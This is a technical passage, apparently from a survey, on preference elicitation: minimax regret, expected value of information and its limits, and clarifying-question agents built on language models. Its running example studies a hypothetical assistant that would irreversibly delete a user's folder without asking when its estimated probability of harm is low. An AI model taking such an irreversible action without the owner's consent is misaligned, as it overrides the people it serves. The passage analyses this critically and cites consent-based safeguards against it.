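| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Item 5 is the minimax regret choice, although it is not the best item at any value of $w$. The best pair to show is items 1 and 4, with a setwise max regret of 0.07. Each is a risky recommendation alone, but one suits people who care about the second feature and the other people who care about the first. Showing the two items with the lowest individual max regrets, 5 and 2, would give a setwise max regret of 0.45.

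To judge the same set as a question, Viappiani and Boutilier calculate the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer and take the largest. This value is never higher than the set's setwise max regret as a shortlist, because after the answer the system could at least recommend the item the person picked. For any question, the best single recommendations after each possible answer form a new shortlist. The person's utility function must be consistent with one of the answers, and the shortlist contains the recommendation for that answer, so the shortlist's setwise max regret can't exceed the largest regret that the question could leave. The best shortlist of a given size is therefore also a best question of that size.

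In the example, asking people to choose between items 1 and 4 leaves a regret of at most 0.07. The current solution strategy would instead ask about item 5 and its worst rival, item 4, which could leave a regret of 0.10. This question is nearly as good as the first, but as a shortlist, items 4 and 5 have a setwise max regret of 0.45.

The proof assumes that people pick their true favorite, and "best" means best when planning only one question ahead. In a test with 81 artificial products, the exact method did well for about 20 questions and then fell behind a quicker approximation. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many sets tied for the lowest setwise max regret and that some made more informative questions than others.

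One of their approximations builds the set by starting with the minimax regret choice and repeatedly adding the option that causes the largest regret for the set so far. For two options, this is the current solution strategy. In tests with simulated users and a database of 187 rental apartments, the approximation reduced the minimax regret to zero after about 35 questions when each question showed three apartments, and after about 20 when each showed five. Showing the three apartments with the lowest individual max regrets took about 50 questions. The approximation took about 0.7 seconds to choose a pair, compared with 37.5 seconds for the exact method. The exact method took 277 seconds for a database of 506 houses, and it was impractical for sets of three in both databases.

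Toffano and colleagues sped up the exact calculation by ruling out many shortlists at once. Suppose the search has found a shortlist with a setwise max regret of 0.1. A better shortlist must contain, for every possible set of weights, at least one option that falls short of the best by less than 0.1. The program checks whether a partly built shortlist can still be completed to meet this requirement for the sets of weights collected so far. It uses a satisfiability solver, which determines whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. If no completion works, the program skips every shortlist that begins with those options.

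For the 506 houses, this reduced the time to choose a pair to 61 seconds and made it possible to choose a set of three in 182 seconds, though sets of four were still infeasible. The first question is usually the slowest. In tests with 500 random options, none of which was worse than another under all possible weights, choosing the first pair took 16 seconds. After four answers, only about 100 options were still worth considering, and choosing a pair took less than a second.

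## Choosing questions by expected value of information

A system with a prior can choose its questions by expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much an answer should improve its decision on average. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard developed it in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. EVOI is in the same units as utility, so the system can compare it with the value of the user's time and ask only when the answer is worth more.

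### What an answer is worth

Let $P$ be the prior, and let $EU^*(P)$ be the expected utility of the best decision under it, averaged over the possible utility functions. When the person gives answer $r$ to query $q$, Bayes' rule turns $P$ into $P_r$. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define the value of the query as

$$EVOI(q)=\sum_{r}\Pr(r\mid q)\,EU^*(P_r)\;-\;EU^*(P)$$

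The sum is the expected utility of hearing the answer and then deciding. The last term is the expected utility of deciding now.

In the disk-space problem, *p* is the probability that the owner needs the files. Deleting them has an expected utility of 10 − 30*p*, moving them 7 − 9*p*, and clearing the cache 1 − *p*. If the owner always answers correctly, the assistant deletes the files after a "no", for a utility of 10, and clears the cache after a "yes", for a utility of 0. Asking first therefore has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), and the EVOI is this value minus the expected utility of the best action without asking.

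| Probability that the owner needs the files | Best action without asking | EVOI of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | Delete | 20*p* |
| 1/7 to 3/4 | Move to slow storage | 3 − *p* |
| Above 3/4 | Only clear a cache | 9(1 − *p*) |

If answering is a loss of 0.5 for the owner, the assistant asks only when *p* is between 0.025 and about 0.944. Above that range, it is almost certain to leave the files alone anyway. At *p* = 0.02, it deletes the folder without asking, accepting a one-in-fifty chance of destroying something the owner needs. The question is most valuable at *p* = 1/7, where deleting and moving are equally good.

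A free question never has a negative EVOI, because the system can always ignore the answer. If $d^*$ is the best decision before asking, then

$$\sum_r \Pr(r\mid q)\,EU^*(P_r)\ \ge\ \sum_r \Pr(r\mid q)\,EU(d^*,P_r)\ =\ EU(d^*,P)\ =\ EU^*(P)$$

The inequality holds because the best decision after each answer is at least as good as $d^*$. The first equality holds because the updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the prior. If $d^*$ would still be best after every possible answer, the question has zero expected value of information.

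*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) spells out what this argument assumes. The system must update by Bayes' rule and assign the right probabilities to the possible answers. Asking the question must also not change the available actions or their utilities. If the system's prior is wrong, asking may leave it worse off even though it calculates a gain.

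The result also holds only on average. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the owner answers correctly nine times in ten. There is a 3 percent chance that the owner needs the files but mistakenly says "no", and the assistant then deletes files it would otherwise have moved. The question is still worth 1.47 on average, compared with 2.7 if the owner always answered correctly.

### Adaptive utility elicitation

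*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used EVOI to choose questions for pregnant women considering prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about these outcomes. The decision model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask each woman a standard gamble question about every one.

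Chajewska and colleagues estimated a prior from 51 utility functions recorded in an earlier study. Their program finds the best strategy under the current beliefs, asks the question with the highest EVOI, updates those beliefs with the answer, and repeats. Each question is a bound query about the utility of one outcome.

The program stops asking questions when the expected regret of its recommendation, which is the regret averaged over the current beliefs, falls below a threshold. For the disk at *p* = 0.3, moving the files has an expected regret of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, which equals the value of a perfect answer. They are equal because the expected regret of the best current decision is the most that further questions could gain on average. A program that stops at a threshold of 0.02 therefore forgoes an average gain of at most 0.02.

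The program could ask about infinitely many values, but it needs to check only a limited number of them. If the prior treats the outcomes' utilities as independent, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line in the utility of any one outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best value to ask about is always one where two of these lines cross. The same is true of the weight that the disk owner puts on space. Compressing the files and moving them have equal expected utility at a weight of about 0.73. If the prior is uniform between 0.5 and 0.9, asking whether the weight is above that point has an EVOI of 0.041, slightly more than the 0.040 for asking about the midpoint.

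In tests on the recorded utility functions, the program needed very few questions. The ranges below cover different maternal ages, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Stopping threshold | Average questions | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The questions were also fairly easy to answer, because the value in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, and people answer most reliably far from that point. But under the looser threshold, at least one woman would have received a recommendation 0.28 worse than her best option. A stopping rule that limits average loss allows this, whereas a limit on max regret would have required more questions.

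### Looking one question ahead

Both the definition of EVOI and Chajewska and colleagues' program assume that the system will decide right after the next answer. Elicitation usually continues, so a question may also be valuable because it prepares for a better one. Accounting for this means considering every possible conversation. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are nearly a million possible five-question conversations, and the system would have to find the best decision at the end of each one. Chajewska and colleagues call the full calculation intractable, and most later systems also look only one question ahead.

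Boutilier gives an example in which this shortcut fails completely. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user loves two neighboring outcomes, with utilities around 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities around 0.05. Each of the six neighboring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user loves. The system can choose a gamble that gives either outcome of a neighboring pair with equal probability, or a safe seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

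Without more information, each gamble has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe outcome is best. If the system learns that the user loves the first outcome, two pairs remain possible and the better gambles are worth 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. Since no single answer changes the decision, every question has an EVOI of zero, and a one-step system asks nothing. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, that would be a gain of 0.2 for a total penalty of about 0.05, ignoring occasional wrong answers.

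In Boutilier's solution, the POMDP formulation, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that may follow it. A program computes approximate values for many possible states of belief in advance, then chooses each question in hundredths of a second. The advance computation took over three hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The approximations were also loose enough that the system sometimes went in loops or asked pointless questions, whereas the one-step method at least failed predictably on the circle problem.

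The weakness is milder in more ordinary problems. Vendrov and colleagues simulated users choosing among 1,682 films, with each question comparing two of them. Searching every pair for the highest EVOI reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but then lost its lead. It took six questions to cut average regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03. A much cruder method, which asks the user to compare the favorite films of two random users drawn from the prior, took five.

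### When a shortlist is also the best question

Under minimax regret, the best shortlist of options to show someone is also the best question to ask. Viappiani and Boutilier proved the same for expected value of information (EVOI), if people always pick their true favorite.

The proof is the earlier one, with averages in place of worst cases. It also gives a search method, which starts with any set, replaces each item with the best recommendation for someone who picks it, and repeats. Take the earlier example of five items with two features, and suppose the weight on the first feature is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best single recommendation is item 2, with an expected utility of 0.55. Asking people to choose between items 1 and 2 has a value of 0.122. Those who pick item 2 care more about the first feature, and item 4 is better for them on average (0.733 against 0.713).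 Replacing item 2 with item 4 raises the value of the question to 0.124, and another round changes nothing. The set improves more as a shortlist, because the expected utility of the item the person would pick rises from 0.662 to 0.674.

If people sometimes pick the wrong option, a replacement can make the question worse, though Vendrov and colleagues restate a limit on how much worse. The method also has to scan the whole catalog in every round. Their alternative uses invented options that can have any combination of features, adjusts them gradually to raise EVOI, and matches them to real items only at the end. With a million books, 500 sampled utility functions and five books per question, this took about 3 seconds, while a method that builds the set one book at a time took 18. But on a smaller catalog of books, the first questions it found were worth somewhat less, 0.076 against 0.089 for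 the other methods.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain instead, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_u P(u)\log_2 P(u)$, and the gain is

$$IG(q)=H(P)-\sum_r \Pr(r\mid q)\,H(P_r)$$

A perfect answer to a 50-50 question gains one bit, and nothing in the formula depends on what the system will do with it.

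Suppose the disk-space assistant puts *p* at 0.05 and can ask only one question. Asking whether the owner needs the files would gain 0.29 bits. Asking whether the owner wants the final report by email or on screen would gain 1 bit if both are equally likely. If the wrong format is 0.2 worse for the owner than the right one, the question about the format has an EVOI of 0.1, while the question about the files has an EVOI of 1. An assistant that maximizes information gain would ask about the format and then delete the folder without asking whether the owner needs the files.

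Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of EVOI that replaces the user's utility with the logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the truth. The system then aims for an accurate model of the user rather than a good decision. That may suit a system that will reuse the model for many different decisions, and information gain is often easier to compute. For a single decision, it can lead the system to try the user's patience with questions whose answers wouldn't affect the choice.

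### Clarifying questions from language models

Language models have made it easier to ask questions in ordinary words, but an agent still needs a rule for when to stop. Someone who types "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget and the preferred departure time, and would not want to answer questions about everything else. A common rule is to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replaced the threshold with EVOI:

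1. The model lists a probability for each thing the user might want or mean.
2. It writes candidate questions that have a fixed set of answers, and predicts how the user would reply under each possibility.
3. It adds each simulated reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
4. The program computes the EVOI of each question and subtracts a fixed cost. It asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

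The experiments tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, using real doctor-patient conversations, for a reward of 10. In the third domain, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five earlier choices. The fourth was online shopping with details removed from the request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt". The baselines asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or used a confidence threshold.

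Two of the conversations show how the stakes affect the number of questions. When identifying an animal, the EVOI agent stopped after 8 questions with the correct answer, an alpaca, though the model was only 55 percent confident. Waiting for 90 percent confidence would have taken 17 questions. In a diagnosis, stopping at 90 percent confidence gave the wrong disease after 9 questions, while the EVOI agent asked 13 and gave a different diagnosis.

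Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a demanding comparison, since they chose the baseline's settings afterward for each task and cost, and the EVOI agent had no threshold to tune. Both of its clear losses came when questions were expensive, as in these results for Gemini on the combined animal and medical tasks:

| Cost per question | Best tuned baseline | Baseline's score | EVOI agent's score |
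|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 percent confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90 percent confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50 percent confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

An agent with accurate beliefs should never do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The last row suggests that Gemini overestimated the value of its questions. The count of 18 also includes some small shortfalls as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40 on the combined tasks, against 14.14 for EVOI. In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54 and EVOI 0.52.

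Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, accounts for the possibility that the user may correct the agent after it acts, which Dong and colleagues leave out. If corrections are easy and the mistake can be undone, unlike permanently deleting a folder, acting first can be the quickest way to find out what the user meant. REVOIR keeps a short list of plain-language guesses about the user's intent and has the model score how well each one fits the conversation. It then compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including what it would learn from a correction.

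The first test of REVOIR used questions that have several valid readings. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR reached its best average correctness score, 0.55, after 5.6 questions. A version that maximized information gain asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. When users could correct wrong answers, the information-gain version scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed only 3.6.

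The second test was a simulated household in which the agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With some example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 percent of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked five times as many questions. Even an agent that asked at every opportunity scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

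More reasoning did not substitute for an explicit EVOI calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort without giving it that calculation, it asked fewer questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort on writing a better answer to its own interpretation of the request.

Developers can also train a model to ask good questions. Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from written profiles of film viewers. A large model ordered the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each fact that would reveal it. The researchers then removed the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to produce the question that would restore the next missing fact. The trained model asks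 about genres before directors, and directors before special effects.

In conversations of up to ten questions with a simulated viewer, training raised the overlap between the reconstructed and true profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two measures of shared wording. But the training rewards a complete profile, whether or not the facts in it affect which film the viewer should watch, so it resembles information gain more than EVOI. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not test whether the recommendations improved.

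All three projects used language models to simulate the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer with the judgments of human annotators, who agreed in 72 of 89 cases. The team lists tests with real users as a next step.

### When the model supplies the prior and the utilities

Chajewska and colleagues built their prior from women's recorded answers. In the newer systems, the language model estimates the prior, predicts the replies and updates the beliefs. In REVOIR it also scores how satisfied the user would be, because the agent has no access to the true utility. An EVOI calculated this way is the model's estimate of the answer's value.

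The model's estimates may not be consistent with each other. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.3 and assigns probability 0.34 to the owner saying "yes". For an owner who is right nine times in ten, Bayes' rule gives a new *p* of 0.79 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no". A model that generates new probabilities by rereading the conversation might give 0.9 and 0.2. These don't average out to 0.3, so the proof that information that takes no effort to get never lowers expected value no longer applies. The calculation gives the question a value of −0.83, so the assistant would not ask it even if asking took no effort.

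A language model also considers only the few actions it writes down. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and each action the model drafts has a 70 percent chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible action. With one draft, the answer to a question is guaranteed to help only if it raises the best attainable reward by more than 0.335. With five drafts, this threshold falls to 0.052.

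Errors in the utilities are harder to notice. An assistant told to maximize free space would delete the folder whatever the owner answered, so every question about the files has an EVOI of zero, and the assistant never asks. The calculation accounts only for uncertainty that the model represents. Dong and colleagues set the rewards themselves in their 20 Questions and diagnosis tasks, so their results provide little evidence about agents that have to judge the stakes on their own.

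Even with the right utilities, the decision not to ask can depend on a very small probability. At *p* = 0.01, the question about the files is worth 0.2, less than the 0.5 penalty for asking, so the assistant deletes them. If the true probability were 0.03, the question would be worth 0.6 and the assistant should have asked. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases, but neither result suggests that a model can tell 1 percent from 3 percent.

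Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, propose keeping permission out of the calculation. The agent may estimate what the user wants, but a separate record lists what the user has authorized, and only verified consent can change that record. An assistant built this way would have to ask before deleting the folder, however low its estimate of *p*, unless the owner had already allowed it.

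## How the worst-case and expected-value criteria are related

Unlike minimax regret, the expected value of information (EVOI) requires a prior. In the disk-space problem, the two criteria still give nearly the same number. The value of a perfect answer peaks at 20/7, or about 2.86, when the probability *p* that the owner needs the files is 1/7. Moving the files, the minimax regret choice, has a max regret of 3. If the assistant may randomize its choice, it can reduce the max regret to exactly 20/7.

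### The hardest prior

Suppose the assistant deletes the files (A) with probability 1/21 and moves them (B) with probability 20/21. If the owner has no use for the files, the average regret is 20/21 × 3 = 20/7. If the owner needs them, the average regret is 1/21 × 20 + 20/21 × 2, which is also 20/7.

Now suppose that an adversary sets *p* before the assistant acts. At *p* = 1/7, deleting and moving both have an expected regret of 20/7, and clearing the cache has 54/7. Nothing the assistant does can bring its expected regret below 20/7, so no mixture can have a lower max regret either. The general result is

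$$\min_{m}\max_{u\in U}R(m,u)\;=\;\max_{P}\min_{d\in D}\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}[R(d,u)]$$

Here $m$ is a mixture of decisions, $R(m,u)$ is its average regret under utility function $u$, and $P$ is a prior over $U$. The left side is the minimax regret when randomizing is allowed. Under any prior, the expected regret of the best decision equals the value of perfect information, and the right side is the maximum of this value over all priors. Statisticians call the prior that attains the maximum the least favorable prior.

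The left side can't be smaller than the right, because an average regret never exceeds the largest one. Equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies when there are finitely many decisions and utility functions, the system may randomize, and the adversary doesn't see the result of the draw. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same equality for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, actions and time steps. They assume that the reward is known and the effects of actions are uncertain, but the argument also works for an uncertain reward. Infinite sets need further conditions. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) extends the result to continuous states and actions when the set of possible environments is compact and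 the regret is suitably continuous.

Without randomization, the equality becomes an inequality: no prior over the feasible utility set can make further questions worth more than the minimax regret. In the disk example, they are worth at most 20/7, and the minimax regret is 3. If asking the disk owner reduces utility by more than 3, no belief about the owner justifies asking. Likewise, when a regret-based system stops at a minimax regret of 0.02, a system with a prior over the remaining utility functions could gain at most 0.02 on average by asking more questions.

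The least favorable prior depends on the criterion and on the available decisions, as Lim and Park point out, and is not an estimate of anything. If the assistant can also pay for the file-repair service in the earlier example, the least favorable *p* rises from 1/7 to 37/54, or about 0.69, although the owner is no more likely to need the files. When the owner's weight on disk space lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the least favorable prior puts 57 percent of the probability on exactly 0.9 and the other 43 percent on exactly 0.5, which would not be a plausible belief about a real person.

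A system using maximin prepares for the hardest prior, which in the disk problem is *p* = 1, certainty that the owner needs the files. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid maximin because an adversary who minimizes utility could make every reward zero. A system using minimax regret prepares for the situation in which knowing the answer would be most valuable. In one of their experiments, an agent chose repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates, and the two options looked alike beforehand under the priors that caused the most regret.

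At *p* = 1/7, deleting and moving the files are equally good on average, so this prior does not settle which to choose. Deleting alone, however, has a max regret of 20. Only the mixture guarantees an expected regret of at most 20/7, and that guarantee holds only before the draw. The draw has a one-in-21 chance of selecting deletion, and if it does and the owner needs the files, the regret is still 20. For a single irreversible action, moving the files for certain seems easier to defend, and its max regret is only 1/7 higher than the mixture's.

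### When the prior is wrong

An assistant that believes *p* is 0.01, as before, deletes the files without asking, to avoid the 0.5 penalty for a question. If *p* is really 0.2, deleting has an expected utility of 10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4, while asking first would have given 10 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 7.5.

A wrong prior does harm only if it changes the decision. For example, an equally large error is harmless when the assistant believes *p* is 0.3 but it is really 0.49, because the assistant asks the question, which is the best choice at both values.

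There is a general limit on the damage. Let $\hat P$ be the system's prior and $P$ the correct one, and let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the example, $\delta$ = 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Write $\bar R(d,P)$ for the expected regret of decision $d$ under $P$, and suppose that every regret lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Switching from one prior to the other moves at most $\delta$ of probability, and each unit of it can change the regret by at most $R_{\max}$. The expected regret of any fixed decision therefore changes by at most $\delta R_{\max}$. If $\hat d$ is the best decision under $\hat P$ and $d^*$ is the best under $P$, then

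$$\bar R(\hat d,P)\le\bar R(\hat d,\hat P)+\delta R_{\max}\le\bar R(d^*,\hat P)+\delta R_{\max}\le\bar R(d^*,P)+2\delta R_{\max}$$

The outer steps switch priors, and the middle one holds because $\hat d$ is the best decision under $\hat P$. A prior that is off by $\delta$ therefore raises expected regret by at most $2\delta R_{\max}$. For the disk, if we count "ask first" as a decision with a regret of 0.5, the limit is 2 × 0.19 × 20 = 7.6, and the actual increase was 3.5.

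The limit is not very informative when $R_{\max}$ is very large. Suppose the folder may hold the only copy of a thesis, so wrongly deleting it has a regret of 20,000. If the assistant believes that *p* is 0 when it is really 0.001, the limit is 40, more than everything else at stake. The loss itself is also large, since deleting has an expected regret of 20, compared with about 3 for moving the files. The assistant would rarely discover the mistake from data, because it would need to check about 3,000 similar folders to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one that mattered. Moving the files still has a max regret of 3, however valuable the thesis is.

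### The price of caution

If the prior is right, ignoring it lowers total utility. Suppose *p* really is 0.01 and the assistant handles 1,000 such folders. Deleting them all gives a total utility of 990 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 9,700. Moving them all, the minimax-regret choice, gives 990 × 7 − 10 × 2 = 6,910. Moving loses at most 3 per folder under any prior, but here it loses 2.79 per folder on average, or 2,790 in total.

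Minimax regret loses much less expected value if the assistant can ask. Asking has a regret of 0.5 whether or not the owner needs the files, so minimax regret always recommends it here. At *p* = 0.01, asking is only 0.3 per folder worse than deleting without asking. The assistant that wrongly believed *p* was 0.01 lost 3.5 by not asking, about as much as it would lose by asking needlessly about a dozen folders.

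Worst-case planning may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Minimax regret reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) recommends minimax regret for settings such as medicine, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it, and contrasts it with Bayesian methods, which adapt the policy during use.

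### Rules in between

If a system knows something about *p* but not its exact value, it can use a set of priors and choose the decision whose highest expected regret over that set is smallest. Lim and Park describe this rule, called Gamma-minimax regret. The rule gives the ordinary expected-utility choice when the set contains only one prior, and minimax regret when it contains every possible prior.

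Suppose the assistant knows only that *p* lies between 0 and a ceiling *c*. The highest expected regret is 20*c* for deleting, 3 for moving and 9 for clearing the cache. If the assistant minimizes this worst case without randomizing, it deletes the files only if *c* is below 0.15. To delete them, it needs evidence that few owners want such folders back, which is easier to get than a precise probability.

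Excluding extreme priors also lets the system learn from imperfect answers. Suppose the owner answers correctly nine times in ten and says "no". If the set contains every *p* from 0 to 1, updating each prior by Bayes' rule leaves the range unchanged. Lim and Park note that a worst-case rule updated this way learns nothing from the data. If the ceiling is 0.5, the answer lowers it to 0.1, and the assistant can delete the files. Like minimax regret, the rule can still select one plan before the data arrive and another afterward.

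Another compromise keeps a single prior but focuses on the bad end of the distribution. Delage and Mannor propose a percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. They present it as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. The system chooses the policy that guarantees the highest value with a given probability, such as 95 percent. In the disk example, it deletes the files whenever *p* is at most 0.05, because the guarantee can exclude the worst 5 percent of cases. Above 0.05, the guarantee must cover the case in which the owner needs the files, so the system switches directly to clearing the cache. The size of the loss in the excluded cases makes no difference, so at *p* = 0.04 the system would delete the thesis too.

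Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging over the worst cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to a reward function that a system infers from human demonstrations. They choose the policy π that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,r)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,r)]$$

Here $\psi$ measures how well the policy does under reward function $r$, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of $\psi$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability mass. Setting λ to 1 gives the expected value, and setting it to 0 gives the CVaR. Brown and colleagues add that this problem is a linear program and can be solved efficiently, whereas optimizing a percentile is NP-hard.

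When *p* = 0.03, the tail is 5 percent and λ = 0, the owner needs the files in three fifths of the tail, so deleting scores 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8. Moving scores 1.6 and clearing the cache 0.4, so the assistant moves the files. In effect, the rule multiplies *p* by 20. More generally, scoring an action by its 5 percent tail gives its worst expected utility over all priors that make no utility function more than 20 times as probable as the original prior does. CVaR is therefore also a worst-case rule over a set of priors, but it uses utility instead of regret.

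The table shows what each rule does with the disk when the assistant can't ask or randomize.

| Rule | Deletes the files | Moves them | Only clears a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | *p* below 0.143 | *p* from 0.143 to 0.75 | *p* above 0.75 |
| Regret over priors from 0 to *c* | *c* below 0.15 | *c* above 0.15 | Never |
| 95 percent promise | *p* up to 0.05 | Never | *p* above 0.05 |
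| CVaR, 5 percent tail | *p* below 0.007 | *p* from 0.007 to 0.0375 | *p* above 0.0375 |
| Minimax regret | Never | Always | Never |
| Maximin | Never | Never | Always |

Above *p* = 0.0375, CVaR is more cautious than minimax regret. Like maximin, it counts unavoidable losses. Brown and colleagues offer a variant that subtracts the demonstrator's performance from the policy's. They call it baseline regret, though the baseline is the demonstrator, who may not have acted optimally, rather than the best available policy.

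A designer can also combine the two criteria by maximizing expected utility subject to a limit on max regret. With a limit of 5, the assistant would never delete the files without asking, but it could still use *p* to choose among the actions within the limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a related 1952 proposal by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann.

### Experimental comparisons

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, compared a minimax regret method with a Bayesian one that uses a prior. Their simulated users wanted the best selection from 100 items under a weight limit, judged on five objectives whose importance the system didn't know. The Bayesian method calculates how much the user would lose on average by getting each option instead of each rival, counting the loss as zero when the rival is no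 better. It recommends the option whose largest average loss is smallest and asks the user to compare it with the rival that causes that loss.

With 24 percent of the answers wrong, the minimax regret method stopped after fewer questions, but its recommendations never exceeded 94 percent of the best possible utility, and in three quarters of the 50 problems they reached at most 90 percent. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian method's recommendations reached at least 95 percent in three quarters of the problems. It did so with an inaccurate prior, which was broad and centered on equal weights even though each simulated user cared about only one objective. However, the simulated errors came from the same error model that the Bayesian method used, an advantage it would not have with real people.

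Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the opposite risk, that a convenient prior is wrong. They generated five sets of 16 possible environments and compared the minimax regret policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret, as expected, since it minimizes that quantity. In a larger test, with infinitely many possible environments of five states and two actions each, they could only approximate the solutions. They evaluated each policy under six priors and judged the minimax policy the most robust overall.

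Brown and colleagues tested their mixture on two small problems. In the first, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of aging machines without knowing how much damage neglect will cause. The expected-value policy never replaced anything, because the average damage was low. Policies that gave some weight to the tail replaced parts in older machines, which greatly improved the worst cases and slightly worsened the average result. In the second, an agent saw one demonstration of a route that avoided red squares, then had to choose routes from places the demonstrator never visited. The mixture did better than both a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one, on average and in the tail. But they scored every policy on reward functions drawn from the system's own beliefs, so they didn't test what happens when those beliefs are wrong. They state that their method does not guarantee safety.

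Which criterion performs better depends on the difficulties built into the experiment. A prior with a model of error does better when answers are often wrong, but the worst-case rule does better when the prior is unreliable. *Incremental elicitation of preferences* reports that even among methods without a prior, the choice between minimax regret and an optimistic counterpart depends heavily on the setting.

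### When the true utility function is missing

Neither criterion protects someone whose utility function the system has ruled out. The max regret bound covers only utility functions in the feasible set, and expected value gives no weight to a utility function whose prior probability is zero. No answer can raise that probability above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer.

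The assistant also chooses worse questions. In the earlier example, the owner has a program that reads the folder every minute, so moving the folder loses 40. If the assistant hasn't considered that such a program might be running, asking about running programs can't reduce the max regret and has an EVOI of zero, so neither criterion would lead the assistant to ask the question that would expose its mistake.

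A wrong answer may also make the system more confident as its recommendations get worse. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, note that after a wrong answer the calculated regret keeps falling while the true regret can rise. They add that Bayesian methods rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 after every answer, which hides that no remaining utility function fits the answers well. A designer could still check for a poor fit using the rescaling factor, which shows how improbable the answers were.

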